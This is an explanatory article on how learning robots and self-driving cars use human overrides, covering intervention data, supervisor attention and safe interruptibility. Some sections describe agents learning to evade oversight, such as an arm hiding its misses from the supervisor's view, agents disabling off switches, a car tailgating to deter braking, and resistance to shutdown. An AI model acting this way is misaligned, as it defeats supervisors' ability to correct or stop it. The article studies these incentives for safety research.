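# How learning agents should treat human overrides: evidence from robots and self-driving cars

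## What an override is and what a learning agent can do with it

An override is any event in which a person stops an autonomous machine or replaces its action with their own. Safety drivers override self-driving cars by braking or grabbing the wheel. Operators override robot arms with a button or a handheld controller. If the machine doesn't learn, an override doesn't change how it behaves later. But many robots now keep learning while they work, and for them every override is also data. How the learning algorithm uses that data affects the machine's later behavior, whether or not anyone is watching. Here, the *agent* is the machine together with its learning algorithm, and the *supervisor* is the person who watches it and can override it.

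### One takeover, step by step

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, illustrates the subject with a single episode. A robot arm reaches for a mug and misses. An operator takes control remotely and corrects the arm's motion. Then the operator lets go, and the arm finishes the task by itself. A useful log of this episode has five parts:

1. The steps before the override, when the arm is still in charge and the attempt is going wrong.
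2. The intended action, meaning the command that the arm's software proposed and the operator replaced.
3. The moment of takeover.
4. The correction, meaning the actions that the operator performs while in control.
5. The handback, and whatever the arm does after it.

The boundaries depend partly on the equipment. In *RaC* (2025), a method for collecting robot training data, the operator presses a side button on a virtual-reality controller to take control of the arm and releases it to give control back. The *RaC* protocol ends the episode after the correction, so there is no fifth part. The first part has no natural beginning, so *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed number of steps before the takeover, and the same number after the handback if the episode continues.

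The second part is the easiest to lose because the intended action never happens. Suppose the arm was about to push forward, but the operator backed it off and the mug stayed upright. A log that pairs the intended push with the upright mug wrongly credits the push for the result of the operator's action. *Physical AI* therefore calls for recording both the proposed and the executed action, along with what triggered the takeover and how the episode ended. It also calls for recording the takeover's purpose, since pulling the arm away from danger teaches something different from showing it how to finish the job.

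Even the actions recorded as human are not always purely human. The robot in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (2026) runs at ten control steps a second and learns actions in chunks of sixteen, so operators must hold each intervention for at least 1.6 seconds. If an operator lets go too early but judges that the robot's own action was close to the desired one, the researchers fill the gap with the robot's action. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) deliberately mixes the software's command with the operator's input to control a robot hand and arm. The operator's input dominates in a full takeover, while in "copilot" mode the software mostly controls the robot and the operator makes small adjustments. This mixed control is called *shared autonomy*.

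### Stops, takeovers and disengagements

A *takeover* is an override in which a person controls the machine for a while and then hands it back. The *correction* is what the person does while in control. A *stop* is an override that only halts the agent, so it has a moment of override but no correction for the agent to copy. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) points out that such a signal marks a behaviour as unacceptable without specifying a replacement.

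For self-driving cars, a *disengagement* is the end of a vehicle's autonomous mode, though the exact definition depends on the reporting rule. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a rule of California's Department of Motor Vehicles that has since lapsed, counted a deactivation when the technology detected its own failure or when safety required the test driver to take manual control immediately. Manufacturers had to report whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated each one. The number of disengagements can be higher or lower than the number of overrides, because the rule included disengagements initiated by the car's own software, which are not overrides, and excluded overrides that safety did not require.

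### What an action is worth, with and without a supervisor

Most research on learning from overrides uses the language of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A *state* describes the situation at one time step, such as an open gripper ten centimetres to the left of a mug. An *action* is what the agent does there, and a *reward* is a number that scores the result. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies them by a *discount* $\gamma$, a number below 1. The *value* of a state or an action is the total discounted reward to expect from it. For a policy $\pi$, with $R_t$ for the reward at step $t$, that is

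$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t\Big].$$

The part of a learning system that estimates values is its *critic*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reward is 10 when the gripper holds the mug and 0 otherwise, with a discount of 0.9 per step. The arm can try a quick grasp, which takes one step and misses half the time. When it misses, it knocks the mug over and the attempt ends with no reward, because it has not learned to recover. The value of the quick grasp is therefore $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. The arm can instead line up first, which takes one step longer but always works. Lining up is the better policy, with a value of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

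If a supervisor takes over after every miss and needs two more steps to grasp the mug, a miss becomes worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. The quick grasp is then worth $(10 + 8.1)/2 = 9.05$, slightly more than lining up.

Both figures for the quick grasp are correct. They are values of different policies, the arm's own and the one that arm and supervisor carry out between them. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, write the second as a mixture:

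$$\pi'(a \mid s, h) = g(h)\,\pi_h(a \mid h) + \big(1 - g(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

Here $h$ is the recent history of states and actions, $g$ is the probability that the supervisor steps in, and $\pi_h$ is the supervisor's policy. The formula splits an override into two decisions, when to intervene and what to do next, and a learner can use either one alone.

Which value an agent learns depends on its algorithm. *On-policy* learning estimates the value of the policy being carried out, while *off-policy* learning estimates the value of a different one. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes the difference to how the learner updates its estimates. After each step, the learner revises its estimate for the last action using the value of a next action. On-policy methods use the next action the agent selected, even if it was a random experiment, whereas off-policy methods can use the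 best one known.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the classic example, an agent that walks beside a cliff and occasionally takes a random step. Q-learning, the standard off-policy algorithm, learns the short route along the edge because it values the route as if the random steps would never happen, so the agent keeps falling off while it learns. Sarsa, the standard on-policy algorithm, includes the random steps in its estimates and learns a safer route farther from the edge.

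An override resembles one of those random steps, in that something other than the agent's policy picks the action. In the mug example, on-policy learning from the joint record of arm and supervisor gives the quick grasp a value of 9.05, while an off-policy estimate for the arm's present policy gives 5. Q-learning estimates the value of the best available policy. After enough examples of the supervisor's recovery, it also arrives at 9.05, but on the assumption that the arm will perform the recovery itself.

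So whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not determine how an agent will respond to overrides. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, illustrate this with Sarsa. When a supervisor has replaced the next action, Sarsa's update can use either the action that the agent's policy would pick or the action that the machine executed. Both versions are reasonable readings of the same on-policy algorithm. The version that uses the policy's action disregards the overrides in the long run, as Q-learning does, while the version that uses the executed action takes them into account.

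### Ignore it, learn from it or predict it

An agent *ignores* overrides when its training is designed so that they do not influence the final policy, a property called safe interruptibility. The agent can still use the record of a missed grasp to learn how mugs tip and slide, while keeping the supervisor's habits out of its values. The main reason to ignore overrides, according to Langlois and Everitt, is that if people override a car during training but will not be there after deployment, the car should not learn to rely on them. The drawback is that the agent ignores anything that changes its actions, so it also fails to avoid damage to its own motors.

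To *learn from* an override is to let it change the policy, and here one phrase covers several quite different updates.

An agent can treat the correction as a demonstration and raise the probability of the supervisor's actions in the states where the supervisor took them. The supervisor's skill limits how well this works. The timing of the correction also limits what the agent learns. In the mug episode, the correction begins after the miss, so copying it teaches the arm to recover but does not change the quick grasp.

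Treating the override as a penalty works in roughly the opposite cases. Pronovost and colleagues assign a reward of −1 to a step that triggers a stop and 0 to every other step. The agent can learn from this without a human correction, so the method suits a button that only stops it. However, the method relies on the timing of the stop to show which step was wrong, and people react late. Bahety and colleagues describe earlier work that also treats the steps before the takeover as negative evidence.

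A third option is to add a reward bonus to the steps in which the supervisor is in control, as Teegavarapu and colleagues do. The bonus encourages the agent to try the supervisor's actions without requiring it to copy them, which matters if the supervisor is clumsy or has a different solution in mind from the one the agent is converging on.

Finally, an agent can treat the whole event as evidence about goals. Bahety and colleagues describe a robot that bumps a mug into a coffee machine while setting the mug down on a tray. The supervisor's path around the machine fits only that arrangement of objects, but the reason for it, keeping clear of the machine on the way to the tray, applies wherever the machine stands. Several reasons can explain the same path, so their method also has the supervisor describe the correction in words, and checks each candidate explanation against all the recorded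 corrections of that type.

An agent that *predicts* overrides estimates $g$, the chance that the supervisor is about to step in. Steps without an intervention are as useful for this as takeovers. In the mug example, a good predictor would put the chance at one half for a quick grasp and at zero for lining up. A forecast has an effect only when another part of the system acts on it, for example by slowing the arm or alerting the supervisor. If a planner uses the forecast to choose actions, it shapes behaviour much as a penalty does. A designer can also combine treatments. For example, a robot might both copy corrections and forecast takeovers.

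### Avoiding the supervisor and provoking the supervisor

An *avoidance incentive* is a learned reason to act so that overrides become less likely, whether or not the agent does the task better. A *provocation incentive* is a learned reason to act so that they become more likely. Small changes in accounting are enough to create either one, as the invented mug numbers show:

| What the learner counts | Quick grasp | Lining up first |
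|---|---|---|
| The arm alone | 5 | 9 |
| The arm and the supervisor's rescue | 9.05 | 9 |
| The same, with a penalty of 1 per takeover | 8.55 | 9 |
| The same, with a bonus of 1 per human-controlled step and no penalty | 9.91 | 9 |

In the second row, the arm gets no reward for being rescued, but it still has an incentive to provoke rescues because a rescue reduces its return only slightly and the reward doesn't count the supervisor's effort. Without the supervisor, the policy that looked best is worth 5. The bonus in the last row makes things worse in a way that Teegavarapu and colleagues describe. A critic values each action partly by what follows it, so a bonus on the correction also raises the value of the actions just before the takeover, which reinforces the mistake that brought the supervisor in.

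In the third row, the penalty makes the arm line up first, as its designer hoped. But suppose a shelf leaves no room for lining up, and the arm can turn its wrist so that the supervisor cannot see a miss. The quick grasp is then worth 5 if the arm blocks the supervisor's view, since no rescue comes, and 9.05 minus half the penalty if it does not. Hiding is therefore the better choice for the arm whenever the penalty is above 8.1, the value of a rescue.

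Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can avoid having its actions changed. It can seek situations where the supervisor has less power, by hiding or by disabling an off switch ahead of time. Or it can change its current behaviour to avoid triggering the override, which includes looking harmless to whoever is checking. The second way covers real improvement as well as disguise, since a robot arm that learns to line up first also stops triggering takeovers.

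The difference between improving and evading is how well the agent does the task without the supervisor's help. Lining up earns 9 whether or not anyone is watching. The hidden quick grasp earns 5, and it avoids an override the agent needed. An agent that learns only from overrides cannot detect this difference. In an example from Pronovost and colleagues, a supervisor intervenes when a simulated lander descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid every intervention by landing gently or by never going near the ground. If an override scores −1 and everything else scores 0, both strategies get a perfect 0, as would a robot arm that never reached for the mug.

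The *intervention rate* is the share of steps in which a person is in control, or the number of overrides per task or per mile. It has the same weakness when used to measure progress. *Physical AI* warns that a falling rate doesn't necessarily mean improvement if failures rise at the same time, and that an episode in which a person helped still counts as assisted even if the robot finishes it alone.

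## When people override a machine and how good their corrections are

How often people override a robot depends on the people as well as the robot. Two supervisors watching the same robot arm can intervene at different rates, and one supervisor's rate can change between the start and end of a shift. Any algorithm that learns from overrides therefore has to assume something about how people behave, usually that they step in promptly when the machine makes a mistake and then correct it properly. Researchers have started to check this assumption against recordings of real people.

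### What people react to

The most detailed recordings of people overriding robot arms come from Teegavarapu and colleagues. Eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks. They watched two camera views and could take over with a desktop controller. The 24 training runs contain about 200,000 steps, and a person was in control for about 40,000 of them.

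To judge those steps, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its critic to estimate two values. $V^*(s)$ is the value of following the reference policy from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in that state and then following the reference policy. The only reward comes at success, so $V^*$ is roughly $\gamma^d$ when success is $d$ steps away.

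Takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which $V^*$ had levelled off or dropped. The ratio between the $Q^*$ values of the robot's action and the best action was nearly the same whether people intervened or not, which suggests that they weren't reacting to single bad actions. However, participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress, and if their instructions put it that way, the result partly reflects the instructions.

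The researchers turned the finding into a model of when people intervene. It measures progress as the change in value over the last $k$ steps, $\Delta_t = V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$, and the probability $P_t$ of an intervention depends on whether that change is below a threshold $\delta$:

$$P_t=\alpha\ \text{ when }\ \Delta_t<\delta,\qquad P_t=\beta\ \text{ when }\ \Delta_t\ge\delta.$$

The researchers based $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on how often people actually intervened. A single setting for all people and tasks, $k=9$ and $\delta=-0.158$, fitted best.

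The threshold is negative, so the fitted model doesn't count an arm that stands still and makes zero progress as stalled. To count as stalled, the arm's value has to fall. With the paper's discount of 0.99, an arm about 22 steps from success would have to slip back to about 44 steps away within nine steps, which is more like dropping the object than hesitating over it.

On data held out from the fitting, the model did better than two rivals:

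| Model of when people intervene | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Too little recent progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |
| Current action is poor | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| At random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |

Precision is the share of predicted interventions that really happened, and recall is the share of real interventions that the model predicted. The precision of random guessing equals the rate of interventions, so the last row implies that people intervened at about 8.4% of the test steps. The progress model therefore flags about 29% of all steps to find 61% of the interventions, while flagging the same number at random would find 29%. Progress clearly helps predict interventions, but more than four in five of the steps the model flags are false alarms, so it leaves out most of what determines exactly when people take over.

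When people override a robot depends partly on their expertise. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. The robot's movements were recorded, so everyone saw the same run until they intervened. Novices stepped in earliest, citing obvious cues such as a robot stuck near a wall. People who knew more about robots gave it longer to recover. An early override from a novice is therefore weaker evidence of a real failure than a late one from an expert. However, only five participants were experienced, and the statistical test treated all 108 trials as independent although each person contributed four. The designers also built the failures around a robot that gets stuck, so people could be expected to react to stalling.

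Other overrides aren't reactions to failure. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. About 60% accompanied a turn, a lane change or a stop for a light or sign. An algorithm that counted each of these takeovers as a fault would penalise the car when the driver was only following a route.

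Wang and Zhou then examined cases where the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead. They fitted a model of how people brake and ran it forward for one second from the car's actual position. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster, relative to the remaining gap, than it would have been under the braking model. As with the robot arm, takeovers were associated with a shortfall that built up over a short period. Including this shortfall improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because speed and distance already provided most of the information.

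### How good the corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each human action by how much it delayed success:

$$\text{suboptimality}(s,a)=\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the estimated number of steps to the goal after action $a$, and $a^*$ is the reference policy's action in the same state. A score of 1 is optimal. Ordinary human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections averaged 3.16, so by this measure people who took over in mid-task were on course to need about three times as many steps as necessary. A bad starting position can't explain this by itself, since the ratio compares actions from the same position.

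The figure may still understate how good people's corrections were. Close to the goal, losing two or three steps is enough to produce a large ratio. The corrections were also scored by a learned critic, which may undervalue a good solution that its own policy never uses. People and the robot's final policies often used different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right, but succeeded at similar rates of about 70 to 80%.

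A second measure avoids the problem with small denominators. It takes a whole stretch of human control, $k$ steps long, and asks how many steps closer to the goal the robot came for each step taken:

$$\text{progress}=\frac{1}{k}\log_\gamma\frac{V^*(s_t)}{V^*(s_{t+k})}.$$

Progress at the reference policy's pace scores about 1. Of the human segments, 83.0% scored below 1 and 30.1% scored below zero, meaning the robot ended up farther from the goal than when the person took over. Necessary retreats don't count as lost ground, because the shortest route includes them too.

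The corrections contain useful information. Depending on the participant, the human action was better than the robot's proposed action in 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. The low end is close to chance for any single step. A learner that averages over many corrections can still learn the general direction of improvement, but it would be wrong to treat every recorded action as correct.

A collision can look more imminent just after a driver takes over from a car than it did before. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still approaching the vehicle ahead, and calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch to manual driving than it had in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch.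 This doesn't show that the drivers made matters worse, since brakes need time to work and nobody knows what the car would have done if left alone. A learning agent that attributes whatever happens just after a takeover to the driver will therefore often be wrong.

### Why simulated supervisors can mislead

Training a robot under human supervision is slow, so researchers usually use a simulated supervisor to compare learning methods. This is a program with one rule for when to take over and another for what to do next. A common rule for taking over is to intervene when the robot's action is worse than a reference policy's. Other rules, such as the one in MILE, treat the decision to intervene as a noisy choice that depends on what the person expects the robot to do.

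Teegavarapu and colleagues tested how much the timing of interventions matters. They trained robots with six learning methods under three simulated supervisors, which intervened after too little progress, after poor actions or at random. All three supervisors drew their corrections from a half-trained policy that succeeds 50 to 70% of the time. They differed only in timing, but the ranking of the methods changed. HG-DAgger, which copies corrections, seemed to have an advantage when the supervisor reacted to poor actions. HIL, which adds corrections to the data for ordinary reinforcement learning, improved when interventions came at random.

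The result for HG-DAgger makes sense because a copying method needs replacement actions in the states where the robot goes wrong. A supervisor that reacts to each poor action provides them, but real people often let the mistake pass and then demonstrate the recovery. The quality of corrections has a similar effect. Most methods learned well from a simulated supervisor that always succeeded, and copying was competitive, but the methods that relied on copying fell behind when the supervisors were weaker. A benchmark whose supervisor intervenes promptly and never fails will therefore tend to favour copying.

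For comparison, four real people supervised the same six methods on two tasks, 48 runs in all. The progress-based supervisor ranked the methods in exactly the same order as the people did, a perfect result on Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of methods and $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks. Six methods have 720 possible orders, so a perfect match would rarely happen by chance, but beating chance is a weak test. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers $\rho$ only to 0.94, so one close pair can decide whether the match is perfect or just very good. In the results with real people, HIL and RLIF, which penalises the steps before an intervention, were such a pair because both failed to learn in the time allowed.

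The test is also limited because three of the six methods are closely related. One is Q-OIL, the researchers' own method, another is Q-OIL without its copying term, and the third is equivalent to Q-OIL with its bonus for human-controlled steps set to zero. Both tasks had already appeared in the study that supplied the data for fitting the model. A rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between methods, so a simulator could greatly exaggerate the best method's advantage and still score 1. The experiment provides good evidence that timing can change which method performs best, but much weaker evidence that this model can stand in for people on new tasks.

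### Overrides that come late

People have several reasons for waiting. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, had people supervise simulated cars in traffic. Sometimes the supervisor didn't react in time. Sometimes they saw a small mistake and waited to see whether the car would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. The researchers describe all this with a tolerance $\theta$. The person intervenes when the errors over the last $w$ steps add up to more than they are willing to accept:

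$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \theta,$$

where $c^*$ is the person's own sense of how bad each action was. A distracted supervisor has a high tolerance, and so does one who has come to trust the car. This rule is an assumption and not a fit to data, but it has something in common with the progress model, because both depend on a stretch of behaviour.

As in the mug episode, a late correction teaches a robot how to recover from a mistake but not how to prevent it. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a robot corrected after it drifts off its path learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. To measure the effect of delay, they trained a simulated humanoid to copy corrections, using the same amount of data at each of three levels of delay. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones, and early terminations roughly tripled from the shortest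 delay to the longest. A program supplied the corrections because people find the humanoid too hard to control, so human clumsiness did not affect the results.

Even a willing driver needs some time to take over. *Takeover time* usually means the interval between the car's request for help and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews the measurements. Across 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, the mean was 1.14 seconds, and the means for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. An earlier analysis of 520 results from the research literature found an average of 2.72 seconds, with a range from 0.69 to 19.79. The maximum is an outlier, since no other result in the set was above 8.7 seconds (*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated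 Driving*, 2021). These 520 results are averages over groups of drivers, and individual times have a long tail, so some drivers need much longer than the mean.

With these delays, a robot that runs at ten control steps a second would receive the penalty for a stop 11 to 27 steps too late. The lag for a typical override is probably even longer, because most of these drivers were responding to a request, while a person who overrides unprompted must first notice that something is wrong.

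### Overrides that never come

People watching over an automated car get worse at noticing hazards with time. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people watched for hazards in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes, detecting fewer and reacting more slowly as the drive went on. They also found the task stressful, so relaxation alone doesn't explain the decline. Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a similar experiment with 60 drivers. Their accuracy was about 88% at best in the first ten minutes, and it dropped by 7 to 21% over 40 minutes.

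Psychologists call this a *vigilance decrement*. In *Underload on the Road*, McWilliams and Ward (2021) report that most of the decline on such tasks comes in the first 15 minutes, and that it is most likely when the task demands little and the events to watch for are rare. Supervising a reliable machine meets both conditions. One explanation is that holding attention on a dull task uses up mental resources, and another is that the mind wanders. A mistake by the machine may make people more attentive, but perhaps only briefly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing software agents, found that users caught more hidden defects just after a visible failure, but that this advantage shrank once a correct result had come in between.

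When a supervisor's attention fades, the intervention rate falls, which makes the robot seem to be improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot makes a mistake in 10% of its manoeuvres and that the supervisor overrides 88% of the mistakes and nothing else. The intervention rate is 8.8%, and about 1.3% of the manoeuvres without an override are mistakes. If the supervisor tires and catches only 67% of the mistakes, the intervention rate drops to 6.7% and the share of mistakes among the manoeuvres without an override rises to about 3.5%, even though the robot hasn't changed. A learner that treats the absence of an override as approval now gets fewer corrections, and the proportion of bad examples among those it treats as good almost triples.

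A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that an operator who doesn't intervene does not necessarily approve of what the machine is doing. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent one. It was designed not to use emergency braking just to soften an impact, and Uber relied on the operator to do that.

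The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. That leaves little margin given the takeover times above, but the board concluded that it would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

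Almost the whole approach therefore took place without an override, and a learner that treated every step without an override as acceptable would have marked nearly all of it as good driving. The car had already driven that stretch of road once on the same trip, and during that pass the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Nothing happened, and a log of takeovers would look the same as if a careful supervisor had watched and been satisfied.

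The NTSB blamed the crash on the operator's distraction, but it also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the poor monitoring that tends to set in when a system rarely fails. Five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed cameras that trigger an alert when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. A learning system could use the same gaze data to avoid counting driving as approved when the operator wasn't watching.

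## Ignoring overrides: agents that learn as if they had never been interrupted

Many overrides have nothing to do with the machine's performance. A warehouse worker might pause a robot to let a colleague past, or a technician might take it away for maintenance. These interruptions still change what the robot experiences, so a robot that learns from experience can draw the wrong lesson from them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows when an agent's final policy is unaffected by such interruptions.

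### The robot that stays indoors

Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry a box in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back inside, so it gets no reward for that trip. Trips therefore average a reward of only 0.5. If a trip takes as long as a round of sorting, a robot that learns from these averages will stay inside and sort.

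The designer still wants the boxes carried in. The person who interrupted the robot only meant to keep it dry, but the robot's data look the same as they would if carrying boxes in had become half as valuable.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. The warehouse robot would have records of dry trips only, as if it never rained.

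They instead change how the model represents an override. The person is no longer part of the environment. The override becomes a temporary change in the agent's own policy, and it has three parts. A function $I$ determines whether the current state calls for an interruption. An interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ gives the actions to take in the meantime, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. A probability $\theta_t$ determines how reliably the interruption takes effect at time $t$. If the agent's own policy is $\pi$, the machine carries out

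$$\text{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

This is the same kind of mixture as in *Q-OIL*, except that $\theta_t$ is the chance that the machine obeys when someone presses the button, so the designer can set this chance.

Safe interruptibility is a condition on what the agent learns under this mixture. Let the agent learn for $t$ steps while people override it, and then suppose that the overrides end for good. Compare the value of the agent's own policy from that point on, $V^{\pi}$, with the value of the best possible policy from the same point, $V^{*}$. The agent's policy is safely interruptible if the difference disappears with time:

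$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big(V^{*}_t - V^{\pi}_t\big)=0.$$

This has to hold for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, for some sequence of $\theta_t$ that rises to 1.

The definition concerns the learned policy, which is a separate matter from whether the stop button works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" for the second property, meaning that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and the agent cannot tamper with the controls. The warehouse robot could have a perfectly reliable stop button and still learn to stay indoors.

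### Giving up the better route

Orseau and Armstrong prove that an agent can permanently lose reward by accounting for overrides, using an example with two states and a discount of 0.5. In the first state, action $b$ earns 0.9 and keeps the agent where it is. Action $a$ earns 1 and leads to the second state. There, $a$ earns 1 again, but a person may force the agent to take $b$, which earns 0.

If nobody interferes, always choosing $a$ is worth $1/(1-0.5)=2$, and always choosing $b$ is worth $0.9/(1-0.5)=1.8$. Now suppose that a person forces $b$ on half of the visits to the second state. The value of always choosing $a$ is then less than

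$$1 + 0.5\,(0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times 0) + \frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5} = 1.75.$$

The true value is lower because this sum counts only the first possible override. An agent that maximises its reward with the overrides included will therefore choose $b$ every time. For an override probability $\theta$, the bound is $2-0.5\,\theta$, so any probability above 0.4 is enough to make $b$ better.

Because this agent never enters the second state, nobody overrides it. Its intervention rate is zero, which looks like success. But even if people stopped overriding it for good, it would keep collecting 1.8 indefinitely when 2 was available.

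The agent is correctly pursuing its objective, because its policy earns the most reward available as long as people keep stepping in. The designer wants the policy that is best for the task, and the two policies differ whenever an override reduces the agent's reward.

### Where the override enters the update

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, one for each action in each state. After every step, they move the estimate for the last action a little way towards a target:

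| Algorithm | Target for $Q(s_t,a_t)$ |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | $r_t+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')$ |
| Sarsa | $r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$ |
| Safe Sarsa | $r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a')$, with $a'$ drawn from the agent's own policy |

Sarsa's target uses the value of $a_{t+1}$, the next action the machine executes, even if a person forces that action. Q-learning's target uses the highest action value in the next state, whatever the machine does there.

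In the two-state example, suppose both algorithms start with the correct values for the second state without interference, 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. The agent chooses $a$ in the first state, and then a person forces $b$ in the second. Q-learning's target for the first action is $1+0.5\times 2=2$, while Sarsa's is $1+0.5\times 1=1.5$. Sarsa's target is also 2 when nobody interferes, so with overrides on half the visits its estimate moves towards 1.75. The estimate then falls further as the lower estimates enter later targets, until it is below Sarsa's estimate for $b$ in the first state.

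Safe Sarsa needs only a small change to the program. It draws a new action from the agent's own policy and uses that action in the target, even though the machine never executes it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not.

They also prove a weaker version, in which the average gap shrinks to zero over time, for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent. They offer it as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down because shutdown lowers its expected reward. But the proof depends on how they represent overrides. The agent plans as if its own policy will always be in control, so its plans contain no future overrides to avoid.

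### The conditions behind the guarantee

Q-learning finds the best policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and overrides can prevent that. If a person stops a robot every time it approaches a doorway, the robot never learns what is behind it. The guarantee therefore requires $\theta_t$ to stay below 1 during training and reach 1 only in the limit.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that the schedule $\theta_t = 1-c'/\log t$ is sufficient, with random exploration falling off as $c/\log t$. If $c'$ is 1, the machine obeys 90% of button presses after about 22,000 steps and 95% after about 485 million. A robot that runs at ten steps a second takes about 37 minutes to reach 90% and 18 months to reach 95%. Another schedule, $\theta = 1-c'/\sqrt{n}$, depends on the number of visits $n$ to each state. It reaches 90% after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000.

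The proof that the robot will learn the best policy requires the emergency button to fail sometimes during learning, which would be unacceptable for a robot near a cliff. If the button is fully reliable from the start, the proof no longer holds, because the robot may never explore what lies past the point where people stop it. Even then, Q-learning's target leaves out the forced action, so what it does learn isn't biased in the way Sarsa's estimates are. The button may also not need to become reliable as slowly as the proof requires. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) points out that similar slow schedules allow for the extreme case of an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster ones may be enough in practice.

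The guarantee also assumes the reward is correct. Suppose rain damages the warehouse robot, but its reward has no term for damage. The override is the only sign that going out in the rain is a bad idea, and a safely interruptible agent ignores it. The guarantee is therefore more useful when someone pauses a robot for maintenance than when someone takes over because they see that a robot arm is about to break something.

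Even for pauses, ignoring the override is sometimes wrong. A robot that shuts down at two o'clock every night should put down what it is carrying beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong say that such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### When several agents learn together

Overriding one machine can distort what another learns. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam rides in the front car and often brakes by hand. Bob rides behind and never intervenes. Adam's braking slows both cars, which reduces their reward, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car learns to tailgate, because the penalty for driving too close is smaller than the reward it would lose if Adam braked. If Adam later needs to slow down for snow, he can't do so safely.

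Bob's car has an incentive to avoid overrides, even though nobody ever overrode it. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm doesn't prevent this, because Adam's overrides are part of the traffic that Bob's car learns from.

With several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the original definition with *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which doesn't mention an optimal policy. It requires that overrides leave room for exploration and don't affect individual updates. The second condition means that the probabilities of the next update, given the current estimates, state and action, must not depend on $\theta$.

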